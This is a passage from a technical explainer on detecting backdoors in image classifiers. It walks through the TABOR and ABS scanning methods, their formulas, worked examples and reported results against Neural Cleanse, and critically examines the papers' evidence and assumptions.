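The four penalties have six weights, λ₁ to λ₆. TABOR adjusts them much as Neural Cleanse adjusts its single weight. All six start small, so the first search mostly optimizes for fooling the model. TABOR then multiplies or divides every weight by a fixed factor, depending on whether the restored trigger fools the model often enough, and searches again. It stops once none of the penalties changes by more than a small tolerance.

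The program scales all six weights by the same factor, which changes the total strength of the penalties but keeps the ratios set by the user's starting values. For traffic signs, Guo and colleagues started λ₆ at 10⁻² and the others between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. They started λ₁ at 10⁻⁶ for traffic signs and 10⁻³ for ImageNet.

The researchers describe these values as the best they had found by hand. A buyer with an unknown model can't tune the weights this way, because the buyer has no known trigger to compare the results with. To check how much the values matter, the researchers took one traffic-sign model with an 8-by-8 square as its trigger, chose two values for each weight, a factor of 100 apart, and tried all 64 combinations. The restored triggers hardly changed. That is reassuring for this model, but a compact square is the kind of trigger that the penalties favour most.

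### The five-part score

After the search, each class has a restored trigger. Neural Cleanse would now compare the mask sizes. TABOR's preprint keeps the outlier test but gives it a different number for each class:

A = log(‖F‖₁ / d²) + log(s(F) / (d(d − 1))) − log(acc_att) − log(acc_crop) − log(acc_exp)

A planted trigger should get a low score. In the formula, the image is d × d pixels, and F is a binary version of the trigger, with a 1 wherever M ⊙ Δ is above zero, so ‖F‖₁ is the number of pixels in the trigger and s(F) is its smoothness sum. The three rates come from running the model: acc_att is the share of stamped images it misclassifies, acc_crop is its accuracy after the trigger area has been cut out, and acc_exp is how often it gives the target label when given only the important part of the stamped image.

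For example, a search might find two candidate triggers for a 32-by-32 image. One is a solid 8-by-8 square in the corner, with rates of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The other is a scattered pattern of 300 pixels, with a smoothness sum of 600 and rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. Their scores, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Part of the score | Corner square | Scattered pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Size | log(64/1,024) = −2.77 | log(300/1,024) = −1.23 |
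| Smoothness | log(16/992) = −4.13 | log(600/992) = −0.50 |
| Success when stamped | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy with trigger cut out | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Trigger alone | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Total | −6.84 | −0.42 |

In this example, size and smoothness account for about four-fifths of the gap between the two totals. The corner assumption has a weaker effect. If the same square sat in the middle of the image, its smoothness sum would double, adding 0.69 to the total. If it also hid enough of the sign to lower acc_crop to 0.5, that would add another 0.67. The total would then be about −5.5, still far below the scattered pattern's. Whether the scanner flagged the class would depend on the other classes' scores.

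The formulas can fail when the trigger is dark. If black is stored as zero and the trigger is a solid black square, stamping it on a photograph gives the same image as cutting out the trigger area. The main loss then rewards the target label for that image, while R₃ rewards the true one. Black pixels also don't count towards F, so a perfect copy of the square would have size zero, and the logarithm of its size would be undefined. Guo and colleagues used black squares on ImageNet and report that TABOR detected them, so their program presumably stores or handles black differently. Anyone implementing TABOR from the formulas should check how their version handles black.

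### One penalty and a pruning step

In the conference paper, Guo and colleagues describe only two characteristics of unwanted triggers: being too large, and overlaying the real trigger with a margin. They drop the penalties for scatter and for covering the main object, keep R₁ in the search, and turn the idea behind R₄ into a separate step that runs afterwards.

The pruning step starts by stamping the restored trigger on the clean images. It then looks for a second mask, M̂, that keeps as few pixels of the stamped images as possible while the model still answers with the target label:

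minimise ℓ(y, f(x_t ⊙ M̂)) + λ · E(M̂)

The same mask has to work for all the images. It can leave out trigger pixels that have no effect, along with most of the photograph, which differs from image to image. The final trigger is M̂ ⊙ Δ.

The new score measures how much the pruning removed:

A = log((‖M‖₁ − ‖M̂‖₁) / d²) − log(acc_att)

A planted trigger should contain few unnecessary pixels, whereas pruning should shrink a false one a lot. Suppose pruning reduces a planted trigger in a 32-by-32 image from 70 pixels to 64, and the trigger works on 99% of images. Its score is log(6/1,024) + 0.01, or about −5.1. A false trigger that shrinks from 300 pixels to 120 and works on 90% of images scores about −1.6. The trigger's own size no longer affects the score, which should help with large triggers.

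The score is undefined in the best case, when the search restores the trigger perfectly and pruning removes nothing, because it then contains the logarithm of zero. It is also undefined if the second mask is larger than the first. When pruning removes very little, tiny differences in the amount removed can change the score a lot. Removing 0.1 pixels instead of 1 lowers the score by 2.3, as much as removing 10 instead of 100. A clean class whose false trigger happens to lose almost nothing could therefore look like a strong outlier. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm avoids the undefined value, but the choice of constant would then affect which classes the program flags.

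### Verdicts on 100 backdoored models

Guo and colleagues tested the new version on five datasets: MNIST digits, GTSRB traffic signs, ImageNet, and the face datasets LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) and YouTube Face. For each dataset they trained one clean model and 20 backdoored ones, using the poisoning method from "BadNets". The preprint lists the 20 triggers for traffic signs and ImageNet. Each was a square or a Firefox logo, placed in one of two corners at one of five sizes. The largest covered 14 by 14 pixels on traffic signs and 100 by 100 on ImageNet, about a fifth of the image in both cases.

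The researchers compared Neural Cleanse, TABOR and a hybrid called NC++, which applies TABOR's outlier test to the triggers that Neural Cleanse restores. TABOR's score requires a pruned mask, so NC++ must include the pruning step too.

Each cell of the table gives four counts, in this order: models where the scanner flagged only the true target label, models where it flagged the target label and others, models where it flagged only wrong labels, and models it passed as clean.

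| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | NC++ | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 0 / 0 / 4 | 19 / 0 / 0 / 1 | 20 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| GTSRB | 1 / 4 / 1 / 14 | 11 / 0 / 0 / 9 | 15 / 5 / 0 / 0 |
| ImageNet | 2 / 0 / 0 / 18 | 15 / 0 / 0 / 5 | 16 / 4 / 0 / 0 |
| LFW | 16 / 0 / 0 / 4 | 19 / 0 / 0 / 1 | 20 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| YouTube Face | 3 / 12 / 2 / 3 | 17 / 1 / 0 / 2 | 18 / 2 / 0 / 0 |
| All | 38 / 16 / 3 / 43 | 81 / 1 / 0 / 18 | 89 / 11 / 0 / 0 |

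TABOR found the target label in all 100 models, NC++ in 82 and Neural Cleanse in 54. Of TABOR's 46 additional detections compared with Neural Cleanse, 28 came from applying the new outlier test to the same triggers and 18 from TABOR's own search. If only fully correct verdicts count, the new test accounts for 43 of the 51 additional ones. Someone with a working Neural Cleanse program could get much of the benefit by replacing its last step, the outlier test. The search still matters on traffic signs, where NC++ missed nine models and TABOR missed none.

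The preprint's results for Neural Cleanse, its baseline, deserve some suspicion. Wang and colleagues had reported that Neural Cleanse detected white squares of up to 14 by 14 pixels on traffic signs. In the preprint's tests on the same dataset, with squares of 6 by 6 to 14 by 14, it found one of ten. Either the TABOR team ran Neural Cleanse with worse settings, or the method gives very different results on similar models. The second explanation is plausible because Neural Cleanse also missed most backdoors in later tests by Qiu and colleagues. In either case, other laboratories may not find the same gap between TABOR and Neural Cleanse as in this table.

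Guo and colleagues also tested deeper networks on traffic signs and ImageNet and got the same detection results. TABOR and Neural Cleanse both flagged only the correct label in two published face models backdoored by an earlier neuron-hijacking attack, though the restored triggers resembled the real ones less closely than in the poisoned models.

In models with two backdoors, TABOR found both triggers when they had different target labels. When both triggers led to the same label, it restored only one, because the search returns a single trigger per class. In the preprint, Guo and colleagues patched each of these models against the trigger they had found and scanned it again. The second scan found the remaining trigger in the traffic-sign model but not in the ImageNet model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* lists several triggers for one label among the cases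 that can be difficult for trigger inversion in general. A user who repairs a flagged model should therefore scan it again, although a clean second scan doesn't prove that the repair was complete.

### Five clean models

TABOR and NC++ flagged none of the five clean models, while Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged two, the traffic-sign model and the ImageNet model. Five models are weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 45% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all five. The count is also fragile, since Neural Cleanse passed the clean ImageNet model in the preprint.

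The backdoored models give some indirect evidence about false alarms. In 11 of them, TABOR flagged at least one class that had no backdoor, as well as the true target. NC++ did so in only one. On traffic signs, TABOR flagged extra classes in a quarter of the backdoored models. Flagging a clean class is the same kind of mistake whether or not the model has a backdoor elsewhere, although the rates needn't be equal. If TABOR raised false alarms on 11% of clean models, it would still have had a better than even chance of passing all five in this test.

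Guo and colleagues don't regard the extra labels as a serious problem. They mainly want to avoid missing a backdoor, and if the user patches every label that the scanner flags, a false one leads only to some unnecessary retraining. That makes sense for someone who has decided to repair the model. A false alarm on a clean model is much more serious for a buyer deciding whether to reject a delivery or accuse a supplier.

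### A correct verdict from a poor copy

To measure how well a restored trigger matches the planted one, the researchers compared the two masks. Precision is the share of the restored mask that lies on the planted trigger, and recall is the share of the planted trigger that the restored mask covers. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 1 means a perfect match. For an 8-by-8 white square in the bottom right corner of traffic signs, TABOR reached a precision of 0.948, a recall of 0.984 and an F1 of 0.966. Neural Cleanse scored 0.578 on all three measures. Most triggers were restored less accurately. The next table gives the average F1 for each dataset and the attack success rate that remained after the researchers used the restored triggers to patch the models.

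| Dataset | F1, Neural Cleanse | F1, TABOR | Success after patching, Neural Cleanse | Success after patching, NC++ | Success after patching, TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.584 | 0.680 | 30.3% | 18.7% | 11.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.447 | 0.638 | 75.5% | 45.8% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.110 | 0.424 | 89.6% | 39.2% | 5.8% |
| LFW | 0.186 | 0.259 | 47.5% | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| YouTube Face | 0.172 | 0.272 | 36.0% | 23.0% | 4.8% |

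TABOR's restored triggers match the real ones better on every dataset, but it detects backdoors much more reliably than it restores triggers. On LFW it gave a fully correct verdict on all 20 models, although its restored triggers had an average F1 of only 0.259. The preprint's individual results include an extreme case, an ImageNet model whose trigger was a 20-by-20 Firefox logo in the bottom left corner. TABOR flagged the right label even though the restored mask covered 1.1% of the logo and 95% of the mask lay outside it.

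Such a result is possible because the scanner only needs the target label to stand out from the others. A backdoored model may react to a fragment of the trigger, or to a different pattern that has a similar effect inside the network. The restored picture may therefore contain no recognisable logo even when the alarm is correct, and it doesn't reliably show what to look for in incoming images.

TABOR did much better on square triggers than on the logos. In the preprint, its average F1 for squares was 0.77 on traffic signs and 0.64 on ImageNet, compared with 0.50 and 0.21 for the logos. Rewarding smooth, compact masks probably suits a square better than a logo with a curved outline and several colours.

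The preprint's 20 results for TABOR average to an F1 of 0.638 on traffic signs and 0.424 on ImageNet. The conference paper reports the same numbers, although the method had changed in the meantime. The most likely explanation is that the conference paper reused the earlier triggers for these two datasets. If so, its fidelity figures for them are not evidence that the pruning step works.

### Patching and running time

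For the patching test, Guo and colleagues retrained the models on clean images stamped with the restored triggers. The attackers' triggers worked on 96% to 100% of images before patching and on 1.5% to 11.2% after patching with TABOR's triggers. Models patched with TABOR's triggers classified 91.1% to 94.8% of the stamped images correctly, compared with 11.8% to 74.1% with Neural Cleanse's.

The researchers attribute the difference partly to the better triggers. On traffic signs, however, detection seems to explain nearly all of it. Neural Cleanse found no backdoor in 14 of the 20 models and flagged only a wrong label in another. If the backdoors in those 15 models kept working, the average success rate would be about 75% even if the other five never succeeded, and the reported figure is 75.5%. So in the five models where Neural Cleanse flagged the right label, patching must have worked almost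 as well as with TABOR.

The ImageNet results support the researchers' view better. NC++ missed five models there, which would account for about 25 of the 39.2 percentage points. The other 15 models must then have kept an average attack success rate of about 19% after patching, compared with 5.8% for TABOR. It seems that a rough copy of the trigger can be enough to repair a small traffic-sign model, but a model for larger images needs a closer copy.

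TABOR takes two to three times as long as Neural Cleanse to restore the triggers, because its objective is more complicated and pruning requires a second search. Guo and colleagues say the extra time was usually within a couple of hours. At that ratio, the YouTube Face scan that took Neural Cleanse 5.2 hours would take TABOR roughly 10 to 16 hours.

### Attackers who ignore the assumptions

The preprint covers only triggers that are simple shapes or symbols in a corner of the image. Guo and colleagues expect attackers to prefer simple triggers, and they argue that a trigger in the middle of the image could hide the object and make people suspicious. The conference paper doesn't require triggers to be in a corner, but it still covers only regular shapes and assumes that a planted trigger isn't very large or in front of the main object.

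Later descriptions of TABOR sometimes omit the limits it assumes for the trigger. For example, according to *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022), TABOR improves detection without restricting the trigger's size, shape or location. The tests varied all three, but within those limits.

Guo and colleagues concede that an attacker has a reason to break the assumptions and could evade the scanner by doing so. But they argue that the assumptions still make an attack harder, because large or central triggers are easier to notice, either for a person or for a separate program that checks incoming images. They add that a user who doesn't trust the assumptions can drop the penalties and run NC++, whose score doesn't rely on assumptions about the trigger's size, shape or position.

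The argument about visibility works for stickers but not for nearly invisible triggers that cover the whole image, such as the slight warping used by WaNet. The evidence for NC++ as a fallback is also weak. The researchers report results for it only on the 100 models in the table and their five clean counterparts, and the triggers were regular shapes of the kind TABOR expects. NC++ also relies on Neural Cleanse to restore the triggers, and Neural Cleanse's mask-and-pattern formula can't reproduce a warped image.

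An attacker can also leave the sticker unchanged and weaken the backdoor until the target label no longer stands out. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues tested this against Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025). For the poisoned images only, they lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. At one hundredth of the normal rate, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models. Jia and colleagues expect that similar manipulation could defeat TABOR, but they didn't test it. TABOR applies the same outlier test to a score other than mask size, so the effect may differ.

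## ABS: stimulating single neurons to find a trigger

Neural Cleanse and TABOR start from the output and search class by class, whereas ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) starts inside the network. It changes the activation of one neuron at a time, records how the outputs respond, and then searches for a trigger only for the few neurons that look suspicious. Liu and colleagues took the idea from electrical brain stimulation, a technique from the 19th century in which researchers apply currents of different strengths to a brain and observe the response. Artificial neurons are easier to study this way because a program can set an activation to any value, even one that no known input produces.

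### A trigger that one neuron carries

ABS relies on two observations about planted backdoors, the first of which concerns how a network stores the trigger. A poisoned training photograph often differs from its clean original only in the trigger, such as a sticker, so training turns the trigger into a strong feature of the target label. Liu and colleagues expect a single inner neuron, or a small set of them, to represent this feature, and they call such neurons compromised. When a compromised neuron's activation falls within a certain range, the model predicts the target label.

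The other observation is that a universal trigger has to override whatever else is in the picture. The ABS paper illustrates this with two neurons from the same layer, α and β. In a clean model, a label's output is high only in a limited region of the two activations, which forms a hill on a plot. In the backdoored model, the target label's output is also high whenever α is near 70, whatever the activation of β, so a ridge runs across the whole plot. A clean image that gives α = 20 and β = 0 is far from the ridge, but raising α alone reaches it. The same is true of images that start elsewhere on the plot, so one clean image per class can be enough for the scan.

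The argument holds only if the backdoor is universal, each target label has only one trigger, and a single neuron is enough to raise that label's activation. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lists the one-trigger and one-neuron assumptions among the method's limitations. Qiu and colleagues, who reran the released program, concluded that the one-neuron assumption rarely holds in practice.

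### Step 1: the neuron stimulation function

ABS first runs a clean image through the network and records every activation. It then picks a neuron, replaces its activation with a variable x, and recomputes the later layers while keeping the other neurons in the same layer at their recorded values. The neuron stimulation function gives a label's logit, the raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities, as a function of x. Each combination of neuron, image and label has its own function.

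Many networks use a simple activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). Suppose the stimulated neuron feeds two neurons in the next layer, γ and θ, and these determine the target label's output, κ:

γ = relu(0.5x − 10)

θ = relu(0.5x − 30)

κ = relu(γ − 2θ)

The constants −10 and −30 include the contributions of all the neurons that keep their recorded values. A different clean image would change these constants and so shift the curve.

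| x | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| θ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| κ | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The output κ stays at zero until x = 20, rises linearly to 20 at x = 60, and falls linearly back to zero at x = 100. If clean images only give this neuron activations below 20, ordinary testing never reveals the peak.

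The function is piecewise linear: it consists of straight segments, which meet at x = 20, 60 and 100. Liu and colleagues call these turn points. Those at 20 and 60 come from γ and θ, and the one at 100 is where the sum inside κ becomes negative. Any network of ReLU neurons gives a function of this kind, because a weighted sum of straight lines is a straight line, and ReLU can only bend it where it crosses zero. The analysis also covers convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across an image, because the program can rewrite them as ordinary layers.

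ABS can fail on networks without ReLU turn points, such as spiking networks, whose neurons emit discrete pulses instead of continuous activations. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) attributes many false positives on spiking networks to the lack of these turn points.

### Sampling the function

A program could work through the layers and compute every turn point exactly, but the number of turn points can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer has N neurons, the first layer after the stimulated neuron can produce N turn points, which divide the possible activations into about N ranges. Each neuron in the next layer can add a turn point in every range, for a total of about N². After k layers the worst case is O(N^k), so three layers of 100 neurons could give a million turn points. Real networks have far fewer, but Liu and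 colleagues report that their exact program still took hours on a complex model such as ResNet.

ABS therefore samples the function by setting the neuron to a series of values, running the later layers for each one and reading the outputs. It starts at the recorded activation and moves in both directions. When moving up, it takes exponentially larger steps once every label's output has kept a constant slope for several samples. It stops after these steps confirm that the slope no longer changes. When moving down, it checks evenly spaced points until it reaches zero, the lowest activation a ReLU neuron can have.

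ABS can miss a narrow peak if its samples are too far apart. In the example, samples at x = 0, 100 and 200 all give κ = 0, so they miss the peak. To reduce this risk, ABS adds samples between any three neighbouring samples that don't lie roughly on a straight line. It also samples different labels at different points, because a neuron that raises the output for one label often lowers it for others at the same activation.

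Suppose a second label's output is 5 − κ/4. This output is 5 at x = 0, 100 and 200, so sampling it there wouldn't reveal the peak either. At x = 50, 150 and 250, however, the program gets 1.25, 5 and 5. These values don't lie on a straight line, so the program takes more samples between them. At x = 75, for example, it finds κ = 12.5, which reveals the peak. Each run of the later layers returns the outputs for all labels at once, so an implementation could also check every label at every sampled point with almost no extra computation.

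*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the complexity of the stimulation analysis as proportional to the number of neurons. The analysis took Liu and colleagues 35 seconds for one of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks and five hours for a face recognition network with 2,622 classes and millions of neurons. According to Qiu and colleagues, the analysis covers only selected layers because testing all of them could be too slow. A compromised neuron in any other layer would then never become a candidate.

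### Step 2: choosing the candidates

Many neurons, including those that represent ordinary features, raise some label's output when stimulated strongly enough. ABS ranks them by how consistently and selectively they do so. For a given neuron, image and label, the lift is the highest value of the stimulation function minus the label's output on the unaltered run. In the example above, a clean image with x = 10 gives κ = 0, so the lift is 20.

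For each label, ABS keeps only the smallest lift across the clean images, leaving out images that already belong to that label. A planted trigger should work on any image, so a compromised neuron should have a large lift on all of them. The neuron's score is then

score = (largest of these smallest lifts) − (second largest)

The table shows three neurons in a sign reader with three classes and one clean image per class. Each cell gives the lifts on the two images from the other classes.

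| Neuron | Lifts for "speed limit" | Lifts for "stop" | Lifts for "yield" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 and 10 | 11 and 9 | 3 and 2 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| B | 8 and 7 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| C | 15 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Neuron B gets the highest score, although its lifts for "speed limit" are smaller than A's. Neuron A raises "stop" almost as much as "speed limit", so it probably detects something both kinds of sign share. Neuron C has the largest single lift in the table, but it works on only one of the two images. Liu and colleagues show real cases of both problems. In a CIFAR-10 model, a compromised neuron and an ordinary one both raised label 0, but the ordinary one also raised label 7 about as much.

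The measured lift can depend on where sampling stops, because a function made of straight segments can keep rising forever, as γ does in the example, and so have no highest value. An ordinary neuron could therefore get a high score from an activation that no image can cause. Liu and colleagues leave the formal definition of the sampling algorithm out of the paper.

ABS passes the ten highest-scoring neurons to the next step. This cut-off saves time, but it can exclude the right neuron. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, describe a backdoored model from the IARPA programme in which the compromised neuron ranked 134th. ABS searched for triggers using the top ten and failed to find the real trigger.

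### Step 3: building a trigger for each candidate

Stimulation shows what would happen if a neuron had a certain activation. ABS still has to find out whether an input can cause that activation. For each candidate, it searches for a mask and a pattern, using the same stamping formula as Neural Cleanse but a different loss:

loss = w₁ · C − w₂ · a_n(x_t) + w₃ · ‖M‖₁

Here x is again the clean image, x_t the stamped image and M the mask. The candidate neuron's activation on the stamped image is a_n(x_t), and the minus sign makes the search increase it. C is the total change in the activations of the other neurons in the same layer:

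C = Σ |a_j(x_t) − a_j(x)|, summed over all neurons j except n

This term recreates the conditions of the stimulation step, in which only one neuron in the layer changed. The last term keeps the trigger small.

The search needs gradients, but it runs ten times per model regardless of the number of classes. For the face model with 2,622 classes, Liu and colleagues spent five hours stimulating neurons and then only five minutes building the triggers.

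The loss has no term for the target label, so ABS can raise the label's output only indirectly, by raising the neuron's activation. The loss also rewards the highest possible activation, although the label may respond only within a certain range. In the example neuron, a pattern that pushed x from 60 to 100 would reduce the loss but take the target label's output from 20 back to zero. This matters only if some input can push the neuron past the activation where the label's output peaks. A later version, for the IARPA competition, also rewards a higher output for the target label, as Liu, the paper's first author, explains in the notes to the released code. This avoids the problem at least partly.

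The printed algorithm may mislead anyone who reimplements the search. It subtracts the other neurons' old activations from the new ones without taking absolute values, so it would reward lowering those activations instead of holding them steady. The default weights, 10⁻⁴ for the candidate neuron's activation and 50 for the mask, are also puzzling. With absolute values added, covering a single pixel would increase the loss as much as raising the neuron's activation by 500,000 would reduce it, so the best solution would almost always be an empty mask. Yet in tests by Liu and colleagues, varying either weight over a 10,000-fold range made no difference to how well the triggers worked. Their program probably scales the terms differently, so the released code is a safer guide than the formula.

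### The size limit

If the mask grows beyond a set size, ABS adds a much larger penalty. In most of their experiments, Liu and colleagues set the limit at 6% of the image, or about 61 pixels in a 32-by-32 picture. Their claim that ABS is insensitive to trigger size is true only if the limit is large enough. With the 6% limit, ABS rebuilt working patterns for CIFAR-10 triggers covering up to 10% of the image. For triggers covering 14%, the rebuilt patterns worked on only 33% of images. Raising the limit to 25% solved the problem for every trigger size they tried.

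A higher limit also makes it easier to find patterns that fool clean models. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) ran ABS on 552 clean models from the IARPA programme with limits from 400 to 3,200 pixels. At the highest limit, ABS could wrongly flag more than 400 of them. The triggers in the backdoored models from the same set ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a limit low enough to avoid most false alarms would have been smaller than some of the real triggers. A user with an unknown model has to choose the limit without knowing the trigger's size.

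### Confounding between neurons

Building a trigger also helps ABS reject ordinary neurons that passed the stimulation step. That step changes one neuron while holding the others fixed. A real input often can't do this, because several neurons react to the same part of an image and an input that changes one also changes the others. Liu and colleagues call this confounding.

Suppose a label's output is 0.5α − 0.4β, where α and β are the activations of two neurons. Stimulation that raises α alone by 50 raises the output by 25. If α is an ordinary neuron, every input pattern that raises it by 50 may also raise β by 50, and the output then rises by only 5. If α is compromised, the trigger might raise it by 50 and β by only 2, which raises the output by 24.2. A compromised neuron should have little confounding because the trigger has to work on every image, whatever the other neurons' activations.

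Liu and colleagues give an example from a backdoored digit classifier. An ordinary neuron and a compromised one had similar stimulation functions, so both became candidates. The researchers then ran all the available inputs through the model, including poisoned ones. The ordinary neuron's activation never rose above 1.8, which was far below the peak in its stimulation function and too low to raise the label's output at all. A poisoned input drove the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

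The rebuilt triggers show a similar difference. In one group of CIFAR-10 models, they increased the activation of rejected candidates by at most 7.6 times the original value on average, compared with 102 times for compromised neurons. In traffic-sign models of the same design, the figures were 0.12 and 1.7. Some difference is expected, because ABS decides which candidates count as compromised by how well their triggers work. The gap still fits the explanation that the activations of ordinary neurons are hard to raise individually.

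By this criterion, the backdoored models had between two and eight compromised neurons on average, depending on the dataset and network. A trigger built from any one of them could work, so ABS doesn't need to find them all. In 15 models, Liu and colleagues also tried raising the activations of all the compromised neurons together, but the resulting triggers looked no closer to the originals than those built from a single neuron.

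### Triggers that are image filters

For triggers such as Instagram filters, which the stamping formula can't describe, ABS searches for a simple transformation of the image. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of four values: the original pixel and the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around it. The search adjusts the weights.

For example, weights of 1.4 for the pixel, −0.4 for the average and zero for the other two increase contrast. Where the local average is 0.5, they brighten a pixel of 0.6 to 1.4 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.64 and darken a pixel of 0.4 to 0.36. Liu and colleagues used two real filters as triggers: Nashville, which makes a photo yellowish and raises its contrast, and Gotham, which turns it into high-contrast black and white with a bluish tint. Their search covers only transformations that a single layer of this kind can describe.

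A filter affects the whole image, so ABS constrains it by similarity to the original image rather than by mask size. The loss includes a term that favors a high SSIM (structural similarity), a measure of how alike two images are that runs from −1 to 1. Without this term, the search could distort the picture beyond recognition, but giving it too much weight stops the search from changing the picture enough. The triggers worked on 98% of images at the default weight of 10, but on only 25% at a weight of 100.

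### Step 4: testing the trigger on other images

ABS builds each trigger with 30% of the clean images and stamps it on the rest, to exclude patterns that work only on the images used to build them. The REASR, or attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger, is the share of these stamped images that the model assigns to the target label. With one image per class and ten classes, ABS builds the trigger on three images and tests it on seven, so the score can only change in steps of about 14 percentage points. The highest REASR that Liu and colleagues report for a clean CIFAR-10 model is 80%, which seven images can't produce, so they may have scored the triggers on all ten images or on a larger set. The released program includes sets of 10 and 50 images, and Liu notes that using more images can make the results more stable.

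A high REASR is suspicious only if it is unusual for the model. ABS therefore also builds triggers for 100 randomly chosen neurons and checks whether a candidate's score is an outlier among theirs. A candidate's score of 95% stands out if most random neurons score between 10% and 40%, but it is weak evidence of a backdoor if many of them reach 90%, because the model is then easy to fool with small patterns in general. The random neurons require ten times as many trigger searches as the candidates. For one CIFAR-10 network, building the triggers took 80 seconds. If that covers only the ten candidates, the 100 random neurons would add about 13 minutes.

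The paper doesn't specify how far a score must be from the others to count as an outlier. Liu and colleagues report REASR scores instead of verdicts, because the verdicts depend on the program's settings. According to Qiu and colleagues, the released code treats a model as backdoored if the REASR exceeds 88%, without comparing it to random neurons. With seven test images, the trigger must therefore work on all of them, since six out of seven is only 86%. A user who wants the test described in the paper will probably have to add the comparison with random neurons and choose a rule for outliers.

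Even with that comparison, ABS can mistake a natural trigger for a planted one. In some clean CIFAR-10 models, the patterns it built resembled deer antlers and made the model classify other images as deer. If only a few neurons respond to antlers, their scores could stand out from those of 100 random neurons, as a compromised neuron's would.

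## How well ABS detects backdoors and when its assumptions fail

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, covering seven network designs and six datasets. They trained 170 of the backdoored models themselves, using nine triggers: five coloured patches, two faint patterns spread over the image, and the Nashville and Gotham filters. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, they trained three models for each patch and filter, poisoning 1% of the training data for one, 9% for another and 50% for the third. The other seven came from the teams that developed BadNets, Neural Cleanse and the neuron-hijacking attack. ABS received one clean image per class and searched for triggers covering up to 6% of the image.

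### Scores for backdoored and clean models

The table compares the REASR scores, meaning the share of test images that a rebuilt trigger sends to the target label.

| Dataset | Backdoored models | Their REASR | Clean models | Highest clean REASR, by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92 | 90–100% | 80 | 60–80% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 70 | 93–100% | 60 | 33–65% |
| ImageNet | 9 | 90–100% | 1 | 20% |
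| VGG-Face (faces) | 2 | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Age (faces) | 1 | 100% | 1 | 38% |
| USTS (US traffic signs) | 3 | 77–98% | 1 | 5% |

On each dataset, every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one. The lowest backdoored score, 77%, was for the BadNets model with the bomb sticker, a model that has to find signs in a whole street scene. Its clean counterpart scored 5%, so the two are easy to tell apart. But a buyer who had only the backdoored model and used the released program's threshold of 88% would have accepted it.

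The gap between clean and backdoored models is narrowest on CIFAR-10, where some clean models reached 80% and some backdoored ones only 90%. No clean model passed 88%, so a threshold of 88% would have raised no false alarms. But 140 of the 144 clean models classify small CIFAR-10 or traffic-sign images, and they come in groups of 20 that share a design and most of their training data. The other four clean models are the only evidence about false alarms on larger images.

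Liu and colleagues also report only one score for each set of three backdoored models, poisoned at 1%, 9% and 50%. Qiu and colleagues point out that this could be the best of the three scores, in which case ABS might have missed two of the backdoors even where the reported score is 100%.

### Deer antlers

The antler-like patterns that ABS built for some clean CIFAR-10 models come from the training data. Most deer in the dataset have antlers, so some networks learn to treat antlers as strong evidence of a deer. Neural Cleanse also produced such a pattern for the deer class in one of Liu's models, so the problem isn't specific to ABS's method of stimulating neurons.

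An attacker who discovered the antler pattern could use it, so users have some reason to worry, but the pattern is not evidence that the supplier tampered with the model. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a rebuilt trigger already appears in ordinary images of the target class. Antlers appear in photographs of deer, but a yellow square would be a suspicious trigger for the airplane class. This check could wrongly clear a planted trigger designed to look like a feature of the target class.

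### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the same models, both with one image per class and with the full training set. The table shows their results for patches and faint patterns, along with scanning times for one image per class.

| Network | ABS, average REASR | Neural Cleanse, one image per class | Neural Cleanse, all training images | ABS time (s) | Neural Cleanse time (s) |
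|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 98% | 22% | 67% | 115 | 330 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 98% | 27% | 60% | 300 | 820 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 100% | 7% | 73% | 340 | 740 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 100% | 7% | 73% | 1,270 | 1,370 |
| GTSRB, NiN | 100% | 22% | 78% | 234 | 15,800 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 99% | 22% | 60% | 560 | 30,200 |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 98% | 33% | 67% | 1,580 | 50,400 |

On models with filter triggers, ABS averaged 97% to 100%, while Neural Cleanse detected at most 33% even with all the training images. This is expected because Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern can't represent a filter.

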